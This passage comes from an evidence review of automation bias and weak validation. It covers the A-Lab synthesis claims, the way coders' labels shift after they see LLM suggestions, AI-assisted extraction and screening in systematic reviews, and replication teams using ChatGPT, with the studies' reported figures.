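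Measuring the elements in a product would resolve other doubts. For example, the predicted pattern of one A-Lab target, a calcium nickel phosphate, is almost identical to that of a known phosphate without calcium. An electron microscope with an X-ray detector can show whether the calcium is there. In a conference abstract, Ceder (2024) lists electron microscopy among the A-Lab's automated steps. But *Accurate SEM‑EDS Quantification, Automation, and Machine Learning Enable High‑Throughput Compositional Characterization* (Giunto, Fei and Nevatia, 2026) describes fast and accurate measurement of each compound in a powder as an unsolved problem that limits autonomous laboratories.

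A recent study shows how much the standard of success matters. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 compounds from three databases. They counted a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. Three compounds clearly passed, and ten targets formed disordered versions instead. The researchers used a different method and different types of compound from the A-Lab, so their success rate does not directly estimate the A-Lab's.

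### Automation bias or weak validation

The A-Lab case meets the first of the three tests, that the output was wrong or incomplete. Even by the authors' count, four identifications went beyond the evidence, and the original claim of novelty did not hold up.

The case also meets the second condition, that contrary evidence was available with reasonable effort. Palgrave found serious problems by looking at the published patterns, and Leeman and colleagues did their refinements with the same basic software package that the A-Lab used. A specialist spending a full day on each of the 41 products would have needed about two months of work, which is modest for a project of this size. X-rays alone could not have settled every case, but a specialist could have recognised which ones remained open.

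The third test is whether people would have done better if they had given the output less weight, and the evidence for this is thin. Nobody had the same researchers interpret the patterns without the software. The closest substitute is the manual re-analysis for the correction, in which the authors upheld 36 of 40 identifications. By their own standard, trusting the software less would have changed only a few results. But they already knew the software's answers and had defended them in public, so anchoring may have influenced them, although outside reviewers checked the work.

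Many of the problems also came from human decisions. The researchers chose a database label as their main evidence of novelty and did not measure the composition of every product. When they suspected that disorder had caused a poor fit, they looked beyond the automated result, substituted a disordered structure by hand, and still counted the product as a success.

Other chemists have made similar mistakes without an autonomous laboratory. Di Gianluca and colleagues learned only from a later literature search that three of the compounds they had made were already known. One of them was in the main database of known crystals, although the Materials Project still marked it as theoretical. In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt found that a supposedly new tantalum chromium oxide proposed by Microsoft's MatterGen model was a known disordered compound. Di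 Gianluca and colleagues trace its first synthesis to 1971.

"Weak validation" therefore describes the A-Lab case better than "automation bias". Automation bias could still plausibly explain some of the 18 poor fits, which a specialist would have questioned at a glance. The authors may have trusted the software too much to look closely, or they may have seen the bad fits and published them as an honest record of what the machine could do. Records of who inspected each pattern before submission, and what they concluded, would help distinguish these explanations.

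## Human coders who see a language model's labels first

The A-Lab researchers already knew the software's answers when they checked the lab's products by hand. In text labelling, researchers have measured how much seeing a model's answer first sways people by comparing them with others who work without it.

### Turning text into data

Many social science studies examine speeches, news articles, interviews or social media posts. The researchers write a codebook, which defines a set of labels and the rules for using them, and people called coders read each text and assign the labels. The researchers then count the labels or analyze them statistically, for example to test whether one party's manifestos are more right-wing on economic policy than another's.

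Most of these labels have no answer key. Researchers usually have several people label the same texts and measure how often they agree, but raw agreement can be misleading. Suppose a theme appears in 10% of texts. Two coders who assigned it at random at that rate would still agree on 82% of texts (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A common measure, Krippendorff's alpha, allows for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

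Coders who agree on 91% of these texts have an alpha of about 1 − 9/18 = 0.5. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

LLMs can label thousands of texts in the time a person takes to read a few. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) searched 2,143 papers from leading journals and found 27 that used an LLM to measure a social concept, in 50 tasks. Of these tasks, 47 involved labelling data. For eight tasks, the researchers who used the LLM reported no check on the results. For most of the others, they compared the model's output with human labels or some other reference, occasionally on small samples, such as 50 posts out of 68,000.

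Another approach is to have a model propose labels and a person approve or correct them, hoping to combine the model's speed with human judgement. *DALL* (2026) describes this as an increasingly common role for people in data labelling. Some designers expect people to approve labels too readily. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a system for evaluating AI applications, shows reviewers a model's candidate labels but makes them choose a label themselves instead of clicking "approve".

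### The labelling experiment

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how seeing a language model's suggestions affects coders. In their preregistered experiment, 410 online workers made more than 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, with a codebook of 20 labels. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

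A control group saw no suggestions. Three other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4. One group saw them as a line of text under the quote, another saw the same text with a note that it came from AI, and the third saw them as highlighted options in the answer form. The researchers repeated parts of the experiment with suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1, and with conversations from Boston.

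| New York quotes | No suggestions | GPT-4 suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| GPT-4's labels that a majority of coders also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five coders chose | 8% | 28–38% |

The suggestions did not save time, although the assisted coders also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain some of the delay. Those coders reported more confidence and a better understanding of the community, but they did about as well as the control group on questions that checked their understanding of the task.

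Coders adopted the suggestions at a high rate whether or not they knew the suggestions came from AI, and this changed what a researcher would have concluded. "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest of the codebook's three personal motivations for health decisions in the control group, with 4 instances. Among coders who saw text suggestions from GPT-4, it had 19 instances and tied for second.

The control group labelled the same quotes with the same codebook, so the suggestions very likely caused the difference. But the 1999 flight experiment had accurate gauges to check answers against, and this study had no comparable standard for which labels were right. The result is therefore clear evidence that coders deferred to the model, but weaker evidence that they were wrong to do so. Experts, or people who knew the community, might have resisted the suggestions more.

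### Testing a model against labels it suggested

Researchers often use human labels to test a model's performance. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the control group's labels, but the same output averaged 0.79 against labels from coders who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison.

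The evaluation is circular, because the coders had copied some of the model's answers into the answer key. A small example shows the effect. A model and a coder each give 100 texts a yes-or-no label, and for once the truth is known:

- both are right on 60 texts;
- only the coder is right on 20;
- only the model is right on 10;
- both are wrong on 10.

The model is therefore right on 70 texts and the coder on 80. They give the same label to 70 texts, including 10 that both get wrong, so testing the model against the coder's labels gives a score of 70%, which happens to be correct. In a second hypothetical case, the coder sees the model's labels first and adopts half of those they would have disagreed with, 10 of them wrong and 5 right.

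| | Coder works alone | Coder sees suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Model's true accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Coder's true accuracy | 80% | 75% |
| Model's measured accuracy | 70% | 85% |

The model appears to have improved by 15 points, while the labels used to test it have become less accurate. Labels can be unsuitable for testing a model even when that model's help made them more accurate. If the coder had excellent judgement and adopted only the 10 suggestions that were right, the coder's accuracy would rise to 90%, but the model's measured accuracy would be 80%, still 10 points too high.

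Adding more coders does not solve the problem if they all see the same suggestions, because their mistakes become correlated. Researchers normally take agreement between coders as a sign of quality, but shared suggestions raise agreement without making the labels more accurate.

### Tasks with clearer answers

The problem is older than LLMs. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) studied it in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* using parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Linguists had long built reference data by correcting a parser's output. For the study, trained students produced three versions of the labels for 360 sentences, one by checking a person's work and two by correcting the output of different parsers. Each parser scored about 82% against the version based on a person's work and 88% to 89% against the version based on its own output.

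To test quality, the experiment also had a student rank the options wherever the versions differed, without knowing which was which. The student preferred the human-made label in 57% to 64% of cases. People with months of training had failed to correct the parsers' mistakes. This is a better case of automation bias than the vaccine conversations because the students had the sentence and the guidelines in front of them, and those who started from human work produced better labels.

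In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of company emissions. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong. People caught 82% of misspelled numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. On one table where the rules were hard to apply, only 21% accepted a correct suggestion. People who missed errors involving the rules may therefore have lacked the knowledge to judge them. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it cannot distinguish lack of knowledge from deference to the AI.

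Suggestions do not always have a visible effect. In *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a study of hateful posts that combine text and images, annotators labeled 500 new posts without the usual hints from a model. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.57 without hints and 0.59 with them. However, the hints covered the text and the image separately, so the annotators had to judge the combination themselves and had no final answer to copy.

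### What label errors do to conclusions

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often a model's labels lead to a wrong statistical conclusion when nobody corrects them. They had 18 models label the texts from 37 labelling tasks in published datasets, using several prompts for each task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, first with the human labels and then with each set of model labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one they reached with the human labels.

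| | GPT-4o (best) | Llama 3.2 1B (worst) |
|---|---|---|
| Found a difference where the human labels showed none | 26% | 26% |
| Missed a difference that the human labels showed | 32% | 59% |
| Found a difference in the opposite direction | 4% | 16% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31% | 50% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, so it is half the sum of the first three rows. Labels assigned at random had a risk of 53%, only slightly higher than that of the smallest models. Anyone who wanted a particular result could usually get it, because at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference.

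High accuracy gave limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, some labels with an F1 of 0.93 still led to them half the time. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, explain that a model's errors are not random and often correlate with the variables under study. Suppose 20% of posts by men and 20% of posts by women are hostile, with 1,000 posts from each. A model labels the men's posts perfectly but wrongly marks another 100 of the women's as hostile. Its labels are 95% accurate, but they show a highly significant difference of 10 percentage points where none exists.

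The wrong conclusions in the 31% figure include results that moved only from just under the significance threshold to just over it, and errors were most common near that threshold. Using only 1,000 human labels and no model still gave a risk of about 20%, because small samples miss real differences. Baumann and colleagues also treated the human labels as true, after removing texts on which the human coders disagreed. The figures show the risk for someone who trusts a model without checking, but no researcher in the study chose to do so.

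### Newer models

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 models, including some newer than GPT-4o, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Nakamura, Tan and Yean, all doctoral students, also labelled 100 texts from each study themselves, using the same codebooks as the models. In the seven studies where the three agreed with each other most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha of between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven, their own alpha was 0.28, and the same models had alphas of 0.29 to 0.44 with them.

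On this evidence, current models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, although coders who had trained together would probably have agreed with each other more. But the study compared only labels, not the conclusions drawn from them. A model could match human coders on most texts and still make most of its errors in one party's speeches, so the study does not show whether the 31% has fallen.

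Other studies give mixed evidence on whether human and model labels agree. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), human annotators labeled 67.5% of a set of tweets as opposed to abortion, while two models, Mistral and Qwen, put the share at 43.9%. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) reports that human and model labels agreed on the direction of every effect for partisan news topics. That finding covers only topics where every set of labels gave a significant result, which are the easiest cases.

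### Correcting the estimate with independent labels

Researchers can use a model's labels without trusting them if they also have human labels for a random sample. Suppose a model marks 30% of 10,000 posts as hostile. Experts label a random 500 and find that 24% are hostile, while the model marked 31% of the same posts. The model overcounts by 7 percentage points in the sample, so the corrected estimate for the whole set is 30 − 7 = 23%.

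Design-based supervised learning and prediction-powered inference apply this idea to regressions and other analyses. According to Egami and Shin, these methods need no assumptions about the model's errors, but they need accurate human labels and a sample drawn with known probabilities. The experts must also work independently of the model. If they saw the model's labels first and marked 29% of the sample as hostile, the correction would shrink to 2 points and the estimate would be 28%.

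*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends that experts label 5% to 10% of the texts. Using a small sample to correct for the model's errors adds uncertainty. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, one correction method reduced false positives to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrections also raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using only the human labels gave the lowest overall risk on average.

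Egami and Shin propose a method for researchers who have no reliable human labels. It combines three or more models and makes the demanding assumption that their errors are independent once the analysis accounts for the true label and measurable features of the text, such as its difficulty. In the New York experiment, GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (F1 of 0.62) more than either did with the unaided coders, so they may share mistakes that no measured feature explains.

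### When there is no single right label

Coders of the vaccine conversations had to interpret what speakers meant, and reasonable people can disagree about that. If a quote fairly fits two labels, a coder who follows the model has changed the data without making an error. Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagreed with people, and with each other, mostly on texts that also divided the human coders. Rewriting one vague codebook raised agreement among the human coders from an alpha of 0.27 to 0.64. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when a model and a human choose different labels, researchers should not presume the human is right.

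Some of the shift may be an improvement, since people overlook labels in a long list. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), coders looked for clues to a speaker's characteristics, such as being vegetarian. The labels they assigned were nearly always right, but for many categories they found only about half of the cases that an expert later confirmed. That figure comes from texts selected because people and the model had disagreed, so it overstates how much coders normally miss. Still, some of the 15 extra mentions of data in the New York quotes could be real, and the control group may have missed them.

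The labelling experiment therefore does not clearly pass the first test for automation bias, that the output was wrong. But the shift can still do harm when the texts are ambiguous. Coders who work independently tend to disagree about an ambiguous text, which warns the researcher that the label is uncertain. Showing them all the same suggested label removes that warning. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range instead of a single figure. If 200 of 1,000 texts clearly contain a theme and another 100 could go either way, the theme appears in between 20% and 30% of them. If every coder had accepted a model's "yes" on those 100, the study would report 30% with near-perfect agreement.

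## Machine assistance in systematic reviews

A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question using a procedure set in advance. Doctors and policymakers use such reviews to decide which treatments work. Much of the work resembles text labelling, because people read documents and record facts or judgements about them. But a trial report usually contains the answer, such as the number of patients, so researchers can measure whether machine suggestions make reviewers less accurate. The suggestions mostly have not reduced reviewers' average accuracy.

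### Four steps and two readers

After settling on a question, a review team works through four steps before it combines the results:

1. **Search.** The team runs queries in databases, which can return thousands of records.
2. **Screening.** Reviewers read titles and abstracts, discard the irrelevant ones, and read the remaining papers in full.
3. **Data extraction.** They copy details and results from each study into standard tables.
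4. **Risk-of-bias judgement.** They decide whether flaws in a study's design could have distorted its result, for example because patients knew which treatment they were getting.

*Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* reports that a review takes 67 weeks and costs more than $140,000 on average. Much of that time and money goes to duplicated work. *EviStreams* (2026) describes the standard protocol for data extraction, in which two reviewers work independently, a third person settles their disagreements, and blinding guards against anchoring.

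One person screening abstracts alone is not reliable enough. Flemyng, Noel‐Storr and colleagues (2025), in *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis*, cite an estimate that a single screener has a 13% risk of rejecting a relevant study. If a second screener had the same risk independently, and the team kept every study that either selected, it would miss about 1.7% of relevant studies (0.13 × 0.13). The real figure is probably higher, since a badly written abstract can mislead both screeners.

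The other steps are no easier. Up to half of the data elements people extract contain errors, according to Gartlehner, Nussbaumer‐Streit and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*. *Automating risk of bias assessment in systematic reviews* notes that many studies have found low agreement between raters who use the most common risk-of-bias checklist.

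Some teams save time by having one person extract the data and another verify it. *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2024) lists this arrangement alongside independent extraction. AI assistance often follows the same pattern, with the machine extracting the data and a person verifying it. That person's task is like that of the students who corrected a parser's output and left many of its mistakes in place.

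### Early tests with RobotReviewer

RobotReviewer is a machine-learning system that assesses the risk of bias in a trial report and highlights the passages that support each judgement. Its developers trained it on reviews from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health care internationally. In *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials* (2019), Soboczenski, Trikalinos and colleagues gave 41 volunteers four trial reports each. Most of the volunteers had worked on several reviews. RobotReviewer had already filled in the assessment form for two of the four reports, chosen at random. The volunteers made four judgements per report, rating the risk as low or high/unclear, and could change any of RobotReviewer's suggestions.

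Participants took an average of 755 seconds per report with suggestions and 824 seconds without them. After adjustment for differences between participants, suggestions reduced the time by 25%. Participants kept 301 of the 328 suggested judgements (91%) and left 202 of the sets of highlights (62%) unchanged.

One volunteer liked the suggested text "so long as it doesn't make people lazy". Soboczenski and his co-authors replied that people still spent more than 12 minutes on each assisted report and edited over a third of the highlights. This suggests that the volunteers were reading, but it doesn't show that their judgements were right. The researchers checked the suggestions against the users' final answers, which is circular, as is testing GPT-4 on labels it had suggested. The volunteers kept 91% of the suggested judgements, which is sensible if about that many were correct but would suggest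 over-reliance if only 75% were.

In a later trial, *Accuracy and Efficiency of Machine Learning-Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessments*, Arno and colleagues (2022) measured accuracy directly among teams doing health reviews on Covidence, an online review platform. Judgements made with RobotReviewer's help were non-inferior in accuracy, meaning that they were not less accurate than those made without it by more than a margin set beforehand.

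### Data extraction in six working reviews

The largest comparison involving an LLM took place within six reviews already under way. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, compared extraction by Anthropic's Claude, verified by a person, with extraction and verification done entirely by people on the same 63 studies. Adjudicators who did not know which method had produced an entry assessed 9,341 data items.

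| | Claude extracts, a person verifies | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Items correct | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Share of the available data captured | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Share of the recorded data that was right | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Items with a major error | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Chance would not easily explain its two-point lead in accuracy, but could easily explain the difference in major errors. The Claude versions dated from 2023 and 2024, so the result may understate what current models can do.

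The two methods gave the same answer for only 77.2% of items. Methods that are 91% and 89% accurate must both be right on at least 80% of items, so some of the disagreements were probably between two acceptable entries. Gartlehner and his co-authors acknowledge that classifying errors took subjective judgement. The reference standard was also human work, and the preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, describes it as "enhanced human data extraction".

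These figures measure the combined performance of Claude and the verifier. A team could reach 91% because Claude made few errors or because the verifier caught many, and only the second would be evidence against automation bias.

### How many errors the checkers caught

In *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment* (November 2026), Li, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2, a small open model, to judge risk of bias. Two clinicians used it to assess 24 trials, which required 161 judgements. For each judgement, the clinician picked the relevant passage, and the model returned a rating of low, unclear or high risk with a supporting quotation and a short explanation. Two experienced reviewers had independently rated the same trials and agreed on reference answers.

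| | Clinician 1 | Clinician 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's ratings that were wrong | 42 | 43 |
| Wrong ratings the clinician put right | 13 | 18 |
| Ratings still wrong afterwards | 29 | 25 |
| Correct ratings the clinician spoiled | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy before the check | 73.9% | 73.3% |
| Accuracy after the check | 82.0% | 84.5% |

Li and colleagues emphasise that checking improved accuracy and introduced no new errors, but 54 of the model's 85 errors (64%) remained after a check by a clinician told to compare each output with the source. The first clinician spent 330 minutes finding the passages and then 52 minutes verifying all 161 ratings, or about 19 seconds each. Both clinicians left some trials at "low risk" that the reference reviewers had called unclear, which makes the evidence look better than it is, but neither left a rating at "low" where the reviewers had called the risk high.

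The study had no unaided baseline, so although this looks like over-reliance, the same clinicians might have made just as many errors with a blank form. The reference reviewers had taught evidence-based medicine for over ten years and could consult trial protocols, so some of the clinicians' errors may reflect missing knowledge or documents. Li and colleagues also suggest that the model's explanations, which it generated to support its own ratings, may have swayed the clinicians.

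The one randomised trial of extraction from 2026 has an unaided condition, but the trial is tiny. In *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* (Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026), five reviewers summarised and assessed papers on mpox, with or without a summary by OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025. The 20 tasks took an average of 27.5 minutes with the summary and 34.5 without, a difference that could be due to chance. A specialist who did not know the condition marked every response as accurate, but only nine responses came from the assisted condition, so the true error rate with the summary could still be as high as 28%.

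### Why accuracy held up

Few research tasks are as easy to verify as data extraction, where the evidence is a few clicks away. *EviStreams*, for instance, pairs each value with the sentence it came from, so a reviewer can compare the two in seconds. The items are also small and separate, so someone checking a sample size does not have to follow a long argument or accept the model's framing of a problem.

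People still have to spend time on the checks, and in some studies they clearly did. *Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation* reports averages of 4.5 minutes per article for the model alone, 64.5 minutes with human verification and about 240 minutes for extraction by hand. Human verification therefore took about 93% of the time in the combined method.

People working without AI got 11% of items wrong in the six reviews, so a verifier could overlook many of Claude's errors and still be more accurate. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, also found that people did better with assistance from LEADS, a model they had trained on published reviews. Using LEADS, the 16 clinicians and researchers in the study extracted data with an accuracy of 0.85, compared with 0.80 without it, and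 took 26.9% less time.

For extraction, the third test for automation bias is not met on average, because there is no sign that people would have done better by giving the machine less weight. A more careful verifier could still have beaten both methods.

Such a verifier would need to look for missing data. In the six reviews, omissions were the most common error under both methods, while the values that people or Claude did record were almost always right. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) reports the same pattern for LLMs working alone, which were precise but left out key information. A quotation helps a reviewer confirm an entry, but an empty cell has no quotation, so the reviewer has to read the paper to rule out an omission.

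### Studies that nobody sees again

An omission in screening removes a whole study from the review. If a tool wrongly rejects an abstract, nobody on the team has a reason to look at that paper again, and readers of the finished review see no sign that it is missing. A wrongly kept abstract is easier to correct, because someone will read the full paper and discard it.

A screening tool can have high average accuracy and still miss many relevant studies, because relevant studies are rare. Suppose a search returns 5,000 records, of which 50 are relevant. A tool that rejects 10 of the relevant records and keeps 100 irrelevant ones is right on 4,890 records, an accuracy of 97.8%, but it has lost a fifth of the relevant studies. A tool that rejected everything would have an accuracy of 99%. The useful measure is sensitivity, also called recall, which is the share of relevant studies that the tool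 or team keeps.

| Who screens | Relevant studies missed |
|---|---|
| One person, abstracts only (estimate cited by Flemyng and colleagues) | 13% |
| Experts without AI (Wang and colleagues) | 22% |
| Experts with LEADS (Wang and colleagues) | 19% |

The rows come from different tasks, so only the last two are comparable. They suggest that assistance did not make the experts miss more, and it saved them 20.8% of their time. Elicit, which sells review software, reports much lower rates for abstract screening, at 3% for its own models and 2% for two human reviewers. These are the company's own figures, and the rate on a new topic could differ. The Cochrane group's paper on rapid reviews cites an overview in which AI tools made wrong inclusion decisions in 0% to 29% of cases (median 10%).

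Evidence on newer models is encouraging but inconclusive. In *ReviewPilot* (2026), two annotators screened 87 biomedical records and 90 on human-computer interaction without seeing a GPT-6 model's output. The model agreed with each annotator more than the annotators agreed with each other in biomedicine, and about as much in human-computer interaction. This agreement is weak evidence of how well the model identifies the few relevant studies that matter most. In *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026) had GPT-5 and ASReview, a specialised screening tool, rank abstracts for several Cochrane reviews. Both gave low ranks to some studies that the reviews had included, and the researchers concluded that people still need to read every abstract.

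Spot checks are a weak safeguard. In the example above, the tool rejects 4,860 records, including 10 relevant ones. If the team reads a random tenth of the rejections, it has about a one-in-three chance (0.9¹⁰) of finding none of the ten. Losing a random tenth of the relevant studies makes an estimate a little less precise, but losing mostly small or unfavourable trials would bias it.

### What Cochrane and its partners ask for

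Flemyng and colleagues wrote the current joint position of Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. It allows review authors to use AI if they can show that it will not compromise the rigour of the review, and it requires human oversight. Review authors remain responsible for the whole review and must report any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, including its version, purpose and limitations, and any interest they have in the product. All four bodies support the aims of RAISE, a set of recommendations on responsible AI use in evidence synthesis.

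Under the position, review authors should first look for published evaluations of a tool, preferably including some by independent researchers, and consider whether the test data resemble their own topic. A tool tested only on English or open-access papers may not suit a review that needs other papers. If doubts remain, the authors may have to pilot the tool within their own review. The position sets no minimum accuracy. How much error is tolerable depends on who will use the review and for what.

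*ARISMA* (2026), a separate set of guidelines, is more specific about screening. It calls for a pilot set, a target such as 95% recall, a record of every decision that people overrode, and an explicit rule for when reviewers can stop reading a ranked list. A small pilot cannot show that a tool meets such a target. If a tool finds all 20 relevant studies in a pilot, its true recall could still plausibly be as low as 86%. To rule out recall below 95%, the tool would have to find about 59 relevant studies without missing any, and many reviews do not include that many in total.

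Reviewers can also miss errors made by a validated tool. In Li and colleagues' study, clinicians provided the human oversight that all this guidance calls for, but they missed most of the model's errors. In a pilot, teams could record how many known errors their reviewers catch, as well as how many errors the tool makes.

In rapid reviews, one person often does the work of two. Cochrane's advice on these reviews (Gartlehner et al.) rules out fully automating any step but encourages the use of AI as a second reader, for example to re-examine abstracts that a lone reviewer has rejected. A person must still verify the AI's output. Because the AI reads the abstracts after the reviewer, it can recover a wrongly rejected study without influencing the reviewer's first decision.

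A review published in November 2026, *Impact of nutritional factors on the pharmacokinetics of ADHD medication*, compared one researcher's risk-of-bias ratings with those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researcher rated every study without access to the model's ratings, then went back to the source wherever the two disagreed. This prevents anchoring on the model's rating, but an error they both make would go unnoticed.

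## Teams checking published code with and without ChatGPT

Checking a number produced by statistical code is much slower than checking one in an extraction table against its source sentence, because the mistake may lie anywhere in the scripts that cleaned the data, combined files and ran the analysis. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, cite average costs of about $365 to reproduce one study from a top economics journal, and $750 per article for the data editor's work at the American Economic Association. In their randomised experiment, teams with ChatGPT reproduced published results about as often as teams without it, but found fewer than half as many major coding errors.

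### Three tasks in seven hours

The Institute for Replication (I4R) holds replication games, which I4R's *Games & Events* describes as one-day events where researchers work in teams to reproduce published results and detect errors. For the experiment, the organisers held seven such events between February and November 2024. The 288 participants ranged from master's students to professors. The organisers grouped them at random into 103 teams of about three, keeping users of the same statistical software (R or Stata) together, and then assigned each team at random to one of three conditions:

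- **Human-only** (33 teams). Members could not use any AI tool.
- **AI-assisted** (35 teams). Members could use ChatGPT as much or as little as they liked.
- **AI-led** (35 teams). Members had to work through ChatGPT and could not read the paper, the code or the data themselves. If ChatGPT failed to run the analysis, they could run code on their own computers, but only code that ChatGPT had given them.

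Everyone in the two ChatGPT conditions took an hour of training beforehand. Each team received a published paper with its data and code. Teams had seven hours to run the original code and obtain a few selected results, list any coding errors, and propose and run two robustness checks, which are extra analyses that test whether a finding can be trusted.

The organisers used 12 papers from leading journals in economics, political science and psychology. They already knew of errors in these papers but had not disclosed the errors publicly, so ChatGPT could not have drawn on published accounts of them. They trusted the AI-led teams not to look at the files.

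### Major and minor errors

An error counted as major if it could, in theory, affect the claims being tested, for instance by changing one of the main variables, even if it did not overturn the result. Minor errors, such as missing software packages and wrong file paths, are usually easy to fix and do not affect the paper's conclusions.

*Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, gives examples of major errors. One of the 12 papers examined whether arrests and convictions deter terrorism in the European Union. Its outcome was a transformed rate of attacks per head, which should be zero for a country without attacks, but the code gave such countries positive values. The data covered only EU members, and its authors had also entered zero attacks instead of a missing value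 for countries that joined partway through the period.

In a paper on housing discrimination, a variable meant to identify people of colour grouped those recorded as "other" with white people. The code also treated different spellings of a city's name as different cities.

Some coding errors do not stop the code from running. For example, a script that combines two files incorrectly can duplicate rows without any error message, and anyone who reruns it will get the published number. A team can therefore reproduce a result without noticing that it is wrong.

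### What the teams found

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led | *p*, human-only vs AI-assisted | *p*, human-only vs AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% | 0.70 | <0.001 |
| Average time to reproduce them, if successful | 82 min | 93 min | 180 min | 0.51 | <0.001 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.049 | 0.002 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
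| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% | 0.80 | 0.02 |

These *p*-values compare simple averages. After adjustment for the event, the software, team size and members' seniority, human-only teams found about one more major error than AI-assisted teams (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.7, *p* = 0.006). AI-assisted teams were better at reproducing results than AI-led teams (*p* < 0.001). They also found more major errors (*p* = 0.017), but that difference was no longer significant after adjustment (*p* = 0.25).

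AI-assisted teams did significantly worse than human-only teams on only one of the seven outcomes in the main analysis. With seven independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 30%. A strict correction multiplies each *p*-value by seven. After this correction, the adjusted result for major errors is still just significant, at 0.042, but the unadjusted result is not.

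In the 2025 version, the gap appeared only among Stata users, in a comparison of 15 human-only and 16 AI-assisted teams. Among R users, human-only and AI-assisted teams found almost the same number of major errors. Stata and R teams worked on different papers, so a few papers, rather than the software, may explain the gap.

Across all conditions, teams missed an average of 85% of the known errors, major and minor combined. The adjusted estimates imply that even human-only teams missed nearly four in five. AI-assisted teams missed only 4 percentage points more than human-only teams, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

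### Was it over-reliance?

In the 2025 version, Brodeur and colleagues suggested that AI-assisted teams might have followed ChatGPT's advice without looking for more information. For example, a team might have asked ChatGPT to check the code, received a list of small problems and not read the scripts closely itself. Any major error it then missed would be an omission error. This would fit the results, because a chatbot can spot missing packages much more easily than code that runs but does the wrong thing. The AI-assisted teams found more minor errors than the human-only teams, although not significantly more.

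Teams using ChatGPT reported no more false errors than the human-only teams, so there was no sign of commission errors, in which teams accept problems that ChatGPT invented.

If relying on ChatGPT made teams worse at finding errors, teams that used it more should have found fewer. The evidence for this is contradictory. In the 2025 version, teams that sent more than the median of 19 prompts found an average of 0.53 major errors, compared with 0.72 for the rest. In the published version, heavier users found more major and minor errors, though not significantly more.

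The error counts also changed between the two versions. Human-only teams originally found more minor errors than teams using ChatGPT, 1.42 to 0.94, but found fewer in the revised version. The gap in major errors remained after the revision, but the pattern of ChatGPT use isn't reliable evidence for either side. In any case, teams chose how much to use ChatGPT, and those that were struggling may have asked it more questions.

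Several other explanations would produce the same gap:

- **Lost time.** Writing prompts and reading answers takes time and attention away from the code. A team that spent two hours on this could miss errors even if it believed nothing ChatGPT told it. AI-assisted teams took an average of 20 minutes longer to find their first major error, but this difference was not significant.
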